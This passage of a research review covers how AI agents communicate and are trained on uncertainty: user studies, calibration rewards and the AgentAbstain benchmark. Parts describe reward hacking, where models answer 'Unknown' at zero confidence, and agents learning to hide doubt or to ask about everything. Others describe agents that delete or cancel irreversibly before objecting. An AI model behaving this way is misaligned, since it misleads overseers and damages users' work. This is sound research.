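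Poorly aimed hedges could do much more harm with a more accurate agent, because most of the placements they discouraged would be correct. If the agent were right 90% of the time and people accepted placements at the same rates, they would make the right call 59% of the time with these hedges and 75% with descriptions alone. But people might react differently to an agent they knew to be accurate, and the participants here were judging recordings, so their choices had no effect.

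The description is the easiest of these improvements to copy, since it doesn't require the agent to detect its own mistakes. Even when its confidence is high, an office agent should report "Deleted 'Proposal draft (old)', last edited on 12 May" rather than "Deleted the old draft", because the date may help a manager spot a mistake that the agent missed.

### Numbers, labels and words

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of showing a chatbot's confidence. They showed each of 5,151 American adults one screenshot of an answer to a gardening, physics or medical question. Below the answer, participants saw a label (high or low confidence), a percentage (85% or 30%), a more prominent speech bubble with the same label, icons for the sources, or nothing. Another version combined the source icons with confident or doubtful wording in the answer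 itself.

The format the chatbot used to express confidence made little difference to trust. Labels and source icons led to more trust than percentages, by about 0.15 standard deviations, but the differences between formats disappeared when people learned whether the answer was right. The level of confidence also had little effect. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of answers at 3.77 when the chatbot expressed high confidence and 3.62 when it expressed low confidence. Trust fell especially sharply when a confident answer turned out to be wrong.

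The researchers assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right. So the experiment shows how much a confidence display sways people, but not whether a well-calibrated one would help them make better decisions.

Interviews with eight users aged 16 to 29 suggest one reason the displays had so little effect. Most preferred percentages because they seemed more exact, but they disagreed about what the percentages meant. Some took the figure as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought that high confidence meant the chatbot had already double-checked. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

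Phrases like "very confident" are ambiguous too, because people vary widely in what they take them to mean. In a near-tie, an agent can avoid much of the confusion by attaching the numbers to the options. For example, "55 to 45 between these two files" is hard to misread, while "55% confident" could mean any of the things the interviewees suggested.

### How finely to show doubt

An agent can attach its doubt to a whole answer, to each step of its reasoning or to single words. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested all three on 192 people who answered eight hard medical questions with help from an AI. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. One group saw no sign of doubt. The second saw one percentage for the whole answer, the third a diagram with a percentage for each step, and the fourth red shading behind each word, darker where the model had given the word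 a lower probability.

None of the displays made people more accurate. All four groups got between 62% and 66% of the questions right. Shading single words, however, raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. The diagram left agreement unchanged but made people check elsewhere less often. They clicked on a source for 32% of questions, down from 56%, and searched the web for 25%, down from 34%. One participant in this group saw no need to verify because the tool had summarised all the key information.

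The diagram and the single percentage also made people less sure of their own answers. That might be useful if it led them to check more, but with the diagram they checked less.

It is hard to say how much of this came from how finely each version displayed doubt, because the versions also used different graphics and different methods of estimating doubt. People may have found the diagram more thorough or the shading harder to read. The estimates also came from GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model.

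Villavicencio and colleagues cite earlier work in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but...". That is a reason for an agent to write "I lean slightly towards A" rather than "there is some ambiguity".

Word-level shading also suits near-ties badly because it can't reveal an option that the sentence leaves out. If the agent reports "Deleted the old draft" with "old" in dark red, the manager can see that something is doubtful, but not which other file the agent was considering.

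### What people do after answering a question

A clarifying question also changes how people treat what the agent does next. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people each use an AI assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. Each decision had three firm requirements. Half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences, and the assistant's recommendation followed their answers. The other half got a recommendation straight away. In both groups, two of the three recommendations broke one of the requirements.

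| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Satisfaction with the assistant (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |

People who had answered questions also felt less need to double-check. They did not trust the assistant significantly more in general, and neither group was significantly more likely to open the sources.

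The questions seem to have made people more likely to accept both correct and faulty recommendations, without making them worse at telling the two apart. The gap between the acceptance rates for correct and faulty recommendations was 22 points without questions and 24 points with them. Some of the extra acceptance was justified, because the recommendations fit people's preferences better. Requests for changes based on personal taste fell from 19% to 11%.

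But people overlooked more errors on topics that the assistant had asked about. For example, the assistant might ask whether someone wants to install a lock themselves, then recommend one that they can install but that takes two weeks to arrive, when the brief required installation within one week. People accepted 60% of recommendations with this kind of error and pointed out the error in 23% of cases. When the error concerned a topic that the assistant had not raised, they accepted 43% and pointed out the error in 37% of cases.

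Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. Answering a question may make a topic feel settled, or a recommendation that visibly follows someone's choice may look right at a glance. Their experiment can't separate the two, because people in the question group both answered a question and saw a recommendation that followed their choice.

The study doesn't show that asking leads to worse results overall. The researchers planted the same number of errors in both groups, but in real use a good question also prevents errors. Participants also had nothing at stake, and might have read more carefully if they had been spending their own money.

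An agent cannot rely on the person to check what it does with an answer. Suppose the manager had originally asked the office agent to keep anything with client comments. The manager replies "keep B", and the agent deletes A, which contains the client's comments. The manager has just dealt with the drafts and is unlikely to think about them again. The agent should therefore check A against the rest of the instruction before deleting it, and ask the manager again if it finds comments.

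Zheng and colleagues recommend such extra checks on exactly the topics the assistant has asked about. They also suggest showing which requirements the assistant has checked, and sometimes asking people to compare a proposal with their own requirements. They have not tested these remedies, and the last would take more of the person's time.

### Where the experiments agree and clash

All four experiments suggest that changing how readily people accept recommendations is easier than improving their judgment. Confidence labels moved ratings slightly whether the answer was right or wrong, none of the medical displays improved accuracy, and questions raised acceptance of both good and bad recommendations. Only the puzzle experiment found a clear improvement, which came from precise descriptions and from hedges placed using the answer key.

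Expressing doubt had opposite effects on people in different experiments. Hedges made people accept less in the puzzle, but in the medical study, shading doubtful words made them agree more, and the diagram of doubtful steps led them to check less.

A likely reason is that the participants knew different things. People judging the puzzle could see the target, so they could use a warning and a description to catch the error. People answering the medical questions did not know the answers, and a percentage gave them nothing to check against. This explanation is tentative because the studies differ in many other ways.

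If it is right, expressed hesitation should help most when the person has the missing information, as the manager does with the drafts. When neither the agent nor the person knows the fact in doubt, the agent should say where it could be found, not just report a percentage. A link may not be enough, since participants in Zheng and colleagues' study opened the sources for fewer than half of the recommendations.

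### Hesitation in a robot's movement

A robot can show doubt through its movements, without a screen or a voice. Much of the research on this starts from human gestures. *Dance2Hesitate* (Bangalore Raghu, Soukhovei and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Moon and colleagues, who recorded how people hesitate when two of them reach for the same thing at once. Moon and colleagues derived a typical pattern of acceleration from the recordings and had a robot arm follow that pattern when the arm got in a person's way. They then tested whether observers recognised the movement as hesitation and could tell it apart from an abrupt stop. In later work, they showed that such movements can help a person and a robot settle who goes first.

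That kind of hesitation concerns right of way. Hough and Schlangen (2017) studied how sure a robot is about its task, which is closer to a near-tie. Their robot expressed this through how it carried out an action rather than which action it chose. Bangalore Raghu and colleagues report that observers judged the robot's uncertainty more reliably when its designers had built this expression into its movements.

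In *Anatomy of Uncertainty*, Bector, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) tested which movements people read as hesitation. They showed 55 people animations of a robot arm approaching an object in four styles. The confident arm moved quickly and paused once. The curious arm looked at the object from different sides as it approached. The hesitant arm approached slowly, paused five times and backed away three times, by five centimetres each time. The fearful arm jerked back once and shivered.

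Participants picked the intended state more often than any other for all four styles. For the hesitant arm, 34 of the 55 chose "hesitant" and 14 chose "fearful". When they described this arm in their own words, before seeing any options, they used the word "confused" most often. Thirteen mistook the curious arm, which was gathering information, for a hesitant one that could not decide.

Bector and colleagues then changed one feature of the robot's movement at a time and asked people which of two versions looked more hesitant. The number of times the robot backed away had the clearest effect, with 54 people choosing five times and one person choosing once. Backing away further, pausing for longer and approaching more slowly also looked more hesitant. Tilting the robot's hand and changing the speed of its retreat made no clear difference.

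Longer pauses, more retreats and a slower approach also made the fearful arm look more fearful. These cues let observers judge how reluctant the robot was, but were less useful for identifying the kind of reluctance. The study probably overstates how well people read the movements, because participants saw all four videos together and could match some labels by elimination.

The scene had only one object, so observers could not judge which options the robot was unsure between. With two bowls on the table, a robot could reach towards one, stop, and turn to the other. People might well understand which bowls it was choosing between, but they would not know why it was unsure or what it needed from them.

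People might also misread an agent's hesitation. Bangalore Raghu and colleagues warn that a pause can look like caution in one setting and a malfunction in another. In an earlier study that Bector and colleagues cite, observers associated hesitant arm movements with lower competence and a lower chance of success. A robot that pauses only because it doesn't know which bowl someone meant could therefore seem unable to lift either.

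*Dance2Hesitate* is a dataset that could help designers make agents show degrees of doubt. In its 66 recordings, eleven dancers guide a robot arm by hand towards a tower of wooden blocks with slight, significant or extreme hesitancy. A robot trained on them might be able to hesitate more as the margin between its options narrowed. But the paper reports no test of whether observers can tell the three levels apart.

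People also have to notice the signal. In *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a pavement robot that pretended to get stuck in front of ambiguous obstacles, such as a puddle full of leaves, and then flipped open a pair of lenses on top. Anyone who bent down and looked inside saw the robot's view with the doubtful object highlighted, a description of the problem and a request for help. The researchers chose this subtle design to avoid pestering passers-by, but in the first days most people walked past without paying much attention. A waving flag did not help much, so they added a beep.

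A robot that finds two options nearly equal should probably express its doubt through both movement and words. When choosing between two bowls, for example, it can stop well short of both, which is safe and shows people nearby that something is unresolved, and then ask, "The metal bowl or the plastic one?"

### How doubt disappears between agents

Agents often work in chains, where one agent's result becomes the next agent's instruction. Suppose a search agent looks for the old draft and passes a file name to a clean-up agent, which deletes the file. The clean-up agent receives only the name "Proposal draft (old)", so it can't tell whether the search agent was 55% or 99% confident.

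*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the result confidence laundering. A shaky decision looks reliable to the next agent because it arrives as a complete command, a fluent answer or a correctly filled-in field. The clean-up agent may become suspicious if it notices that someone edited the file recently, but it then has to rediscover a doubt the search agent already had, and it may never find out there was a second file. In Shi and colleagues' tests, passing on a signal of uncertainty made every receiving model they tried less overconfident.

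The simplest remedy is for each agent to pass on a confidence score with its contribution. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) calls this "confidence-weighted exchange", because the receiving agent can give more weight to contributions with higher confidence. This works only if the agents are about equally well calibrated. Otherwise, an overconfident agent will outweigh a more accurate one.

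A confidence number can also lose its meaning when one agent passes it to another. If the search agent attaches "55%" to a report about the drafts and the hotel booking, the next agent can't tell which of the two is in doubt or what the alternative is. It has reason to be careful but no other option to try.

The alternative is for an agent to pass on its unresolved assumptions and remaining unknowns along with its confidence, so that the receiver can update its own view. For the drafts, the record might look like this:

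| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Request | Delete the old draft |
| Status | Undecided |
| Options | "Proposal draft (old)" 55%, "Proposal draft" 45% |
| Reason for doubt | The name fits one file and the edit date fits the other |
| What would settle it | The manager's answer, or a message showing which draft is in use |
| Until then | Keep both files |

With this record, the clean-up agent can use evidence that the search agent never saw. Suppose it finds an email in which the manager mentions adding a paragraph to the proposal in May. If such an email is nine times as likely when "Proposal draft" is the file to delete as when the other file is, the odds change from 55:45 to 55:405, and the confidence in deleting "Proposal draft" rises from 45% to 88%. An agent given only the other file's name would have no reason to connect the email with the deletion.

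### Passing on more than words

The same group has built a system that carries out this kind of update automatically. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LProp*, have the first model pass on a list of possible answers. Each comes with a weight and a compressed sample of the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while working on the question. When new evidence arrives, a small trained network revises the weights according to the formula

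new weight of option i ∝ [(1 − α)bᵢ + αpᵢ] × exp(ρᵢ).

Here bᵢ is the weight passed on by the first model, and pᵢ is the weight the option would get from the new evidence alone. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much to rely on the new evidence alone, and ρᵢ is a correction for each option that the network has learned to estimate. The symbol ∝ means the system then rescales the weights to add up to 100%. In the email example, α is 0 and the correction is 0 for "Proposal draft (old)" and about 2.2 for "Proposal draft", which gives the same 12–88 split.

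Tests with two models and four kinds of questions compared LProp with four other ways of handling uncertainty in a chain. On yes/no questions with Qwen3-8B, LProp scored 83%, compared with 75–79% for the others. It also separated right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.80 against 0.70 for the next best. LProp led on both measures for every combination of model and question type, and used the fewest tokens on average.

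The comparison somewhat favors LProp. Three of the four other methods were designed to estimate how risky an answer is, not to revise it, so they had less opportunity to correct a mistake. LProp also had training examples with known answers, which an office agent rarely has. But versions of LProp without the internal activity recovered from fewer errors, so passing on more than probabilities does seem to help.

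The list of options stays fixed after the handoff. If the search agent never considered the edit dates, "Proposal draft" is not on the list. LProp can reserve some weight for "something else", which might make the next agent cautious but won't identify which other file to consider.

Some evidence suggests that words and scores lose part of a model's doubt. In a small experiment for their paper on confidence laundering, Shi and colleagues sampled several answers to each question from a small Qwen model and measured how much the answers disagreed. Of the things the model might pass on, its internal activity predicted this disagreement better than its final answer, a confidence score or a written account of its doubt.

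Shi and colleagues acknowledge that using internal activity has serious drawbacks. A designer needs access to the model's internals, which the companies behind most leading models don't provide. The sending and receiving models have to be compatible. And no person can read what passed between them, so the manager couldn't find out afterwards why the clean-up agent was cautious or careless. Shi and colleagues suggest adding a readable summary for when people need to inspect the decision.

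For most designers, a written record like the one above is the better choice for now. It should stay separate from the agents' prose reports, since an agent that summarises a report may drop the doubtful parts. It should also show which agent produced each figure. If the search agent is 70% confident and two other agents repeat its finding, a receiver that treats the three reports as independent will calculate 93% confidence.

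The clean-up agent may still ignore the record, so the designer should not rely on the agent alone. Ordinary code in the deletion tool can block the deletion of any file listed in a record with the status "undecided".

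## Training agents to hesitate at the right times

Prompts and code can make an agent pause before choosing between the two drafts, but its underlying model may still have learned to guess. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, gets a score for each attempt and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. What it learns about doubt depends on the scores given for wrong answers and for admissions of uncertainty.

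### Why guessing pays

The usual score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know" and a question to the user. An agent that deletes "Proposal draft (old)" when it is 55% confident that this is the right file scores 0.55 on average, while an agent that asks scores 0. Guessing would score higher than asking even at 1% confidence. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that admitting doubt is never the best response under such a score, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. They compare models to students who guess in an exam because a blank answer scores 0.

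Most of the tests that developers use to compare models give no credit for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark answers only as right or wrong.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a follow-up to their earlier work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues show how this affects which models and methods developers choose. They gave four leading models of the time 4,326 short factual questions and tested a safeguard in which each model answered twice and declined to answer if its two answers disagreed. The safeguard reduced errors but lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have dropped it. When scoring deducted a point for each error, the safeguard improved all four models' scores.

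### A penalty for wrong answers

The repair is to make an error score worse than an admission of doubt. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a question or an "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −k. By answering, an agent with confidence p expects to score

p − k(1 − p).

This is above zero when p is greater than k/(1 + k). To make answering pay only above a confidence of t, the designer therefore sets

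k = t/(1 − t).

For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. An agent that is 75% confident has an expected score of 0.75 − 3 × 0.25 = 0 if it answers, the same as if it asks. At 80%, the expected score for answering is 0.20, so the agent should answer. At 55%, as with the drafts, it is −0.80, so the agent should ask. The 2025 paper misprints the penalty as 2, which would put the threshold at 67%, but the 2026 version gives the correct value.

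This is Chow's rule with the scale shifted so that asking scores zero. The 97% threshold for permanently deleting a draft becomes a penalty of about 32, and the 25% threshold for moving it to the trash becomes a penalty of one third. Training with one fixed penalty therefore teaches the agent only one level of risk tolerance. TruthRL, an earlier method, uses a penalty of 1, which sets the threshold at 50%, so in a choice between two options, asking never scores better on average than picking the likelier one.

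### One model for many thresholds

Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the threshold in the prompt, so that a single model can move files to the trash folder readily but require more confidence before deleting them permanently. An early attempt to train this behaviour failed because the model made about as many errors at every threshold.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to a step in GRPO, a popular training algorithm. GRPO has the model answer the same question several times. To rate each attempt, it subtracts the group's average score from the attempt's score, then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. This division often removes the effect of the penalty's size.

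Suppose the model gives two right answers and two wrong ones. With a penalty of 3, the average score is −1 and the standard deviation is 2, so the right answers get a rating of +1 and the wrong ones −1. With a penalty of 9, the average is −4 and the standard deviation is 5, and the ratings are again +1 and −1. The model therefore gets the same training signal from a 75% threshold (a penalty of 3) as from a 90% threshold (a penalty of 9). The penalty changes the ratings only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

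RLEC, a method from He and colleagues, leaves out the division. Large penalties would then outweigh small ones, so RLEC also shrinks all the scores for a high threshold by the same factor, which does not affect whether answering is worthwhile. RLEC phases in this scaling during training. Without it, the model's rate of abstaining swung sharply. When the researchers applied it in full from the start, the model never learned to tell the thresholds apart.

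A small model, Qwen3-4B, was trained on 30,000 mathematics and reading questions and tested on eight benchmarks. As the threshold in the prompt rose from 10% to 90%, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%. When it had to answer every question, it got 46.6% right, compared with 47.1% for a model with ordinary right-or-wrong training, so it lost very little ability.

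An accuracy of 81% is still well short of the 90% specified in the prompt. A threshold in the prompt makes the model more careful but does not guarantee a success rate, so a designer who needs a guarantee still has to calibrate on past choices.

### Scoring stated confidence

A designer can also have the model state its confidence and reward it for an accurate figure. One possible penalty is the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if the choice was right, 0 if it was wrong). If the agent's choice between the drafts has a 55% chance of being right, it minimizes its expected penalty by stating 55%.

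| Stated confidence | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |
| 55% | 0.2025 | 0.3025 | 0.2475 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.4075 |

The claim of 95% does better when the agent happens to be right, but it costs so much when the agent is wrong that the honest figure wins on average. In general, if the true chance is p and the stated confidence is q, the average penalty is

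p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The model can reduce the second term to zero by reporting the true probability. A scoring rule is called proper if reporting the true probability always gives the best expected score.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) combine the two goals. Their method, RLCR, gives the model 1 point for a right answer and subtracts the Brier penalty. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of those paragraphs so that the model had good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other question sets.

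| Model | Calibration error, trained task | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error, new tasks | Accuracy, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.53 | 39.7% | 0.40 | 53.3% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 0.37 | 63.0% | 0.46 | 53.9% |
| The same, with a prompt to analyse its doubt | 0.34 | 62.3% | 0.39 | 52.6% |
| RLCR | 0.03 | 62.1% | 0.21 | 56.2% |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on the trained task but lowered accuracy by about one point. On mathematics, a separate RLCR model had a calibration error of 0.10, compared with 0.26 under the right-or-wrong reward, and almost the same accuracy.

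The right-or-wrong model answered correctly 63% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model with the same accuracy would get the same calibration error and AUROC if it claimed 100% confidence in every answer.

RLCR has two weaknesses that matter for near-ties. It scores confidence in one answer at a time, so nothing forces the figures for competing answers to be consistent. On new tasks, the model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%. An agent like that might report 70% for whichever draft it picked. The figures can also be coarse. When He and colleagues trained their own RLCR model, it stated confidence only in steps of 10 points. With two options, the margin would then jump from 0 to 20 points.

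*RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by also using the confidence a model states during its reasoning. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) points out that if the designer knows the right option for every training example, training directly on the scoring rule reaches the same optimum as reinforcement learning with less noise. This method would suit past choices that the manager has confirmed. Reinforcement learning is better when the agent learns only whether the option it took was right, and not which of several others would have been.

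### Rewards that favour a wrong answer

The Brier score works badly as the only training reward. An agent that reports a well-calibrated 55% confidence receives an average penalty of 0.2475, while an agent that gives an answer certain to be wrong and reports 0% confidence receives no penalty. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking. When they trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 (3B), on the Brier score alone, its accuracy fell to nearly zero. Some models trained with badly designed rewards gave answers such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

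The extra point for a right answer prevents this. Under RLCR, an honest agent expects

p − p(1 − p) = p²,

which rises with p, so the best policy is to give the likeliest answer and the true confidence. At 55% that is worth 0.30, while a deliberately wrong answer is worth 0.

The protection fails if the designer gives calibration too much weight. With a double Brier penalty, the expected score is p(2p − 1), which is negative below 50%. An agent that gave three files probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25% would score better on average by answering "unknown" than by picking the first. With a full-weight logarithmic penalty, which grows without limit as confidence in a wrong answer approaches 100%, the break-even point is about 65%, higher than an agent's honest confidence in most two-way near-ties.

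Tan and colleagues tested these rewards on reading questions with missing sources.

| Reward | Accuracy, easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| With Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| With double Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| With logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

With the double penalty, the model lost proportionally more accuracy on hard questions, as expected if it was choosing which questions to give up on. The penalty did almost no harm on one set of mathematics problems but reduced accuracy to zero on another, so a good result on one kind of task is little evidence that the penalty will be safe on others. The safest starting point is the ordinary Brier penalty plus a full point for correctness.

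### Rewarding useful questions

None of these rewards teaches an agent what to ask. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) reward a question by how much the answer helps a model identify what the user wants. They trained a separate small model, the clarifier, which monitors an agent's work and decides whether to ask the user a question.

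The researchers know the user's true goal in each training task, although the agent doesn't. To score a question, they:

1. Measure how probable the clarifier finds the true goal, given everything that has happened so far.
2. Put the question to a simulated user and add the reply.
3. Measure the probability again.
4. Take the logarithm of each probability and subtract the first from the second. They average over the words or word parts in the goal, so that long goals do not count for more.

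Suppose the manager wants to delete "Proposal draft", and the clarifier gives that file a 45% probability. The clarifier asks which file the manager is still working from, and the reply raises the probability to 95%. Without the averaging, the reward is ln 0.95 − ln 0.45, or about 0.75. The reward is zero if the answer doesn't change the probability or if the clarifier stays silent.

If a simulated user explained everything in reply to "Can you give me more details?", the clarifier would learn to ask that every time. Deng and colleagues therefore used one that reveals a fact only in reply to a specific, relevant question.

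They trained the clarifier on customer service tasks for a shop from τ-bench and tested it on new shop tasks and on airline tasks.

| Clarifier | Shop tasks completed | Airline tasks completed | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 14.3% | 0 |
| Untrained | 16.5% | 13.3% | 4.2 |
| Rewarded by a model that judged question quality | 18.3% | 8.0% | 2.9 |
| Rewarded for the final probability only | 15.6% | 10.0% | 2.4 |
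| Rewarded for the change in probability | 18.3% | 17.3% | 1.3 |

The trained clarifier asked less than a third as many questions as the untrained one, and the agent completed slightly more tasks. Training with the judge's reward worked equally well on the shop tasks but hurt performance on the airline tasks, perhaps because it led the clarifier to write questions that looked good rather than useful ones. Rewarding only the final probability gives the question credit for the probability the agent had already assigned before asking it.

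The drop in the number of questions is more convincing than the gain in completed tasks, which is only about two of the 115 shop tasks and two of the 50 airline tasks. Across five agents, Deng and colleagues report an average improvement of 3.7% in the success rate, with 0.3 extra steps per task.

The reward measures how much information a question yields, but not how much that information matters. If the manager slightly preferred the fourth floor, a question about the floor could receive as much reward as one about the drafts. A designer can correct this by multiplying the reward by the value gap and subtracting a penalty for the interruption. The clarifier also runs only after the agent has used a tool and seen the result. That is fine after a failed search but too late after a permanent deletion, so an office agent would need to run it before any irreversible action.

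### What prompting alone achieves

Prompting makes models hesitate more but does little to make them hesitate at the right times. When Damani and colleagues prompted the right-or-wrong model to analyse its doubt, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. Most of the improvement came from training, since an RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even when it skipped the written analysis. The untrained clarifier asked more than four questions per task without helping the agent.

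Stating the penalty for errors also has a limited effect. The four leading models in the 2026 study by Kalai and colleagues abstained more often when the prompt described a higher threshold. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four still got so many questions wrong that they would have scored better by never answering.

In their survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view about agents that must decide when to use a tool. Fixed thresholds are simple but brittle, while training is expensive but adapts better to a particular kind of work. A designer who can't train the model should therefore rely more on measured confidence and ordinary code than on telling it to be careful.

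### Hedging everywhere

Training can also produce an agent that asks about everything. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, a model that answers every question and gets 70% right scores 0.7 − 2.7 = −2 on average. It could improve by learning which answers to doubt, but declining every question is much easier to learn and would immediately raise its score to zero.

The training tasks must therefore include many cases where hesitation loses points. He and colleagues set the threshold to zero in 10% of their examples so that the model kept practising its best guess. For an office agent, choices like the two hotel rooms serve the same purpose. Booking either room scores 1 and asking a question scores 0, so the model cannot do well by asking whenever two options look alike.

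Even a reward that gives no incentive to answer wrongly can reduce accuracy. Some of the rewards that Tan and colleagues tested punish overconfidence more than underconfidence, and models trained on them generally became less overconfident. But training with the most cautious of these rewards cut accuracy on the easiest third of one set of mathematics problems from 53% to 33%. The cause is unclear, since the theory predicts no such loss.

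### Calibration that does not transfer

RLCR's calibration error was 0.03 on the task it trained for and 0.21 on new ones. The error on new tasks was less than half that of the right-or-wrong model, but it is still large enough that an agent could easily report 75% confidence in choices it gets right 55% of the time. RLEC was also poorly calibrated on obscure facts. On one test of these, the smaller model's accuracy fell short of the requested level by an average of 38 points, compared with 39 for a model with ordinary training.

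Damani and colleagues showed a model 500 written examples of how to analyse doubt before training it on mathematics. Its calibration improved, but its accuracy on other tasks fell to 43.8%, below the 47.8% it had before any training.

These models learned from questions with one right answer, which are unlike a choice between two files or two hotels. A designer should train on near-ties from the agent's own work and hold out some kinds of task to test whether the calibration carries over. The reward should also cover the agent's confidence in the whole task, because an agent can be calibrated on each step and still be miscalibrated on the whole task, as Lin and colleagues showed.

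### Doubt that goes unmentioned

Suppose testers mark an agent down whenever it writes "I'm not sure". The agent can raise its score by finding out more or by leaving the sentence out, which takes less work. It would then look more decisive but make just as many mistakes.

The safest course is to leave expressions of doubt unscored and to penalise wrong choices and needless interruptions instead. Penalising questions can also teach the agent to hide its doubt, so it needs a way to express doubt without penalty, such as a line in the final report naming the other candidate file. If an agent mentions doubt less often after training but makes as many mistakes in near-ties as before, it has probably learned to keep quiet about its doubt.

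## Testing whether hesitation is calibrated

An agent that asks more often after training may have become better at spotting near-ties, or it may just ask about everything. A test can distinguish the two only if it includes cases where asking is the wrong response.

### Why tests need matched pairs

Suppose a tester writes 100 cases like the two drafts, in which the agent should ask before it deletes anything. An agent that asks about everything gets a perfect score. If the tester adds 100 cases in which the agent should simply act, that agent still gets 50%.

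A matched pair is two cases that differ only in a detail that determines whether the agent should act or hold back. For example, the two drafts might contain different paragraphs in one folder and be identical copies in the other. The agent passes the pair only if it asks about the first folder and deletes a file from the second. An agent that always asks, or one that never asks, passes half of the single cases but none of the pairs. An agent that asks at random with probability q passes a pair with probability q(1 − q), which is at most 25%.

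Pairing also makes it harder for an agent to pass for the wrong reason. If every case that needs a question involves deletion and every other case involves hotels, the agent can get full marks by asking whenever it sees the word "delete".

### Agents that act when they should stop

AgentAbstain, which Liu and colleagues published in July 2026, consists of 263 matched pairs of cases set in 42 simulated software environments. The researchers ran 17 models on every case. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both cases right in 59.5% of the pairs, practically tied with Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%.

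Two of the benchmark's eight kinds of problem resemble near-ties. One is an ambiguous action, such as an instruction to clean up a mailbox, which could mean archiving, deleting or unsubscribing. The other is conflicting evidence, as when the user says a meeting is at 2 p.m. but the calendar lists it at 3 p.m. Choosing between the two drafts involves both problems, because "old" is ambiguous and the file name and the date support different choices.

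| Kind of problem | Best pair score | Average of 17 models | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight kinds | 59.5% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 46% | 33.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Ambiguous action | 53.3% (GLM-5) | 39% | 19.2% (GPT-4o) |
| Conflicting evidence | 40.0% (Claude Opus 4.7) | 28% | 15.4% (GPT-5.1) |

Conflicting evidence was the hardest of the eight kinds. Each kind has only 30 to 39 pairs, so a single model's score on one kind could be off by up to 18 points. The averages are therefore more reliable than the rankings. The models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

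Most of the failures came from acting too readily. On average, the models passed 81% of the cases that called for action and 59% of those that called for stopping. When a problem such as conflicting evidence surfaced only during the work, 74% of the failures came after the agent had already seen the problem in a tool's output.

Two agents with similar pair scores can need different repairs. Liu and colleagues separate an agent's ability to tell the cases apart from its general readiness to stop. Let h be the share of should-stop cases in which the agent objects, f the share of should-act cases in which it objects, and z the function that converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Then

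d′ = z(h) − z(f) and c = −½[z(h) + z(f)].

A higher d′ means the agent is better at telling cases where it should object from cases where it should not, and a positive c means it leans towards acting. GPT-5.5 had a d′ of 1.78 and Claude Opus 4.7 had 1.73, so they were about equally good at telling the cases apart. But c was 0.47 for GPT-5.5 and 0.01 for Opus. These figures imply that GPT-5.5 objected in about 66% of the cases where it should have and 9% of those where it should not, while Opus objected in about 80% and 19%. A designer may be able to correct GPT-5.5's lean by changing the prompt, but an agent with a low d′ needs better evidence or better training.

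### Acting first and objecting afterwards

The most dangerous failure is when the agent takes an irreversible action and then objects to it. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. In the office, the agent would delete "Proposal draft (old)" and then write, "I wasn't sure which draft you meant, so please confirm before I go ahead." A manager who reads this will believe both files still exist.

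Liu and colleagues found this in 115 runs, or 2.6% of the runs in which the agent should have stopped. Two models did it much more often. On tasks that would change something, GPT-5.1 did it in 10.1% of such runs and GPT-5.2 in 8.6%. An agent can also fail this way on only part of a task. When asked to clear three items, Claude Opus 4.7 cleared one, a usage history, and then asked about the other two because it could not find them.

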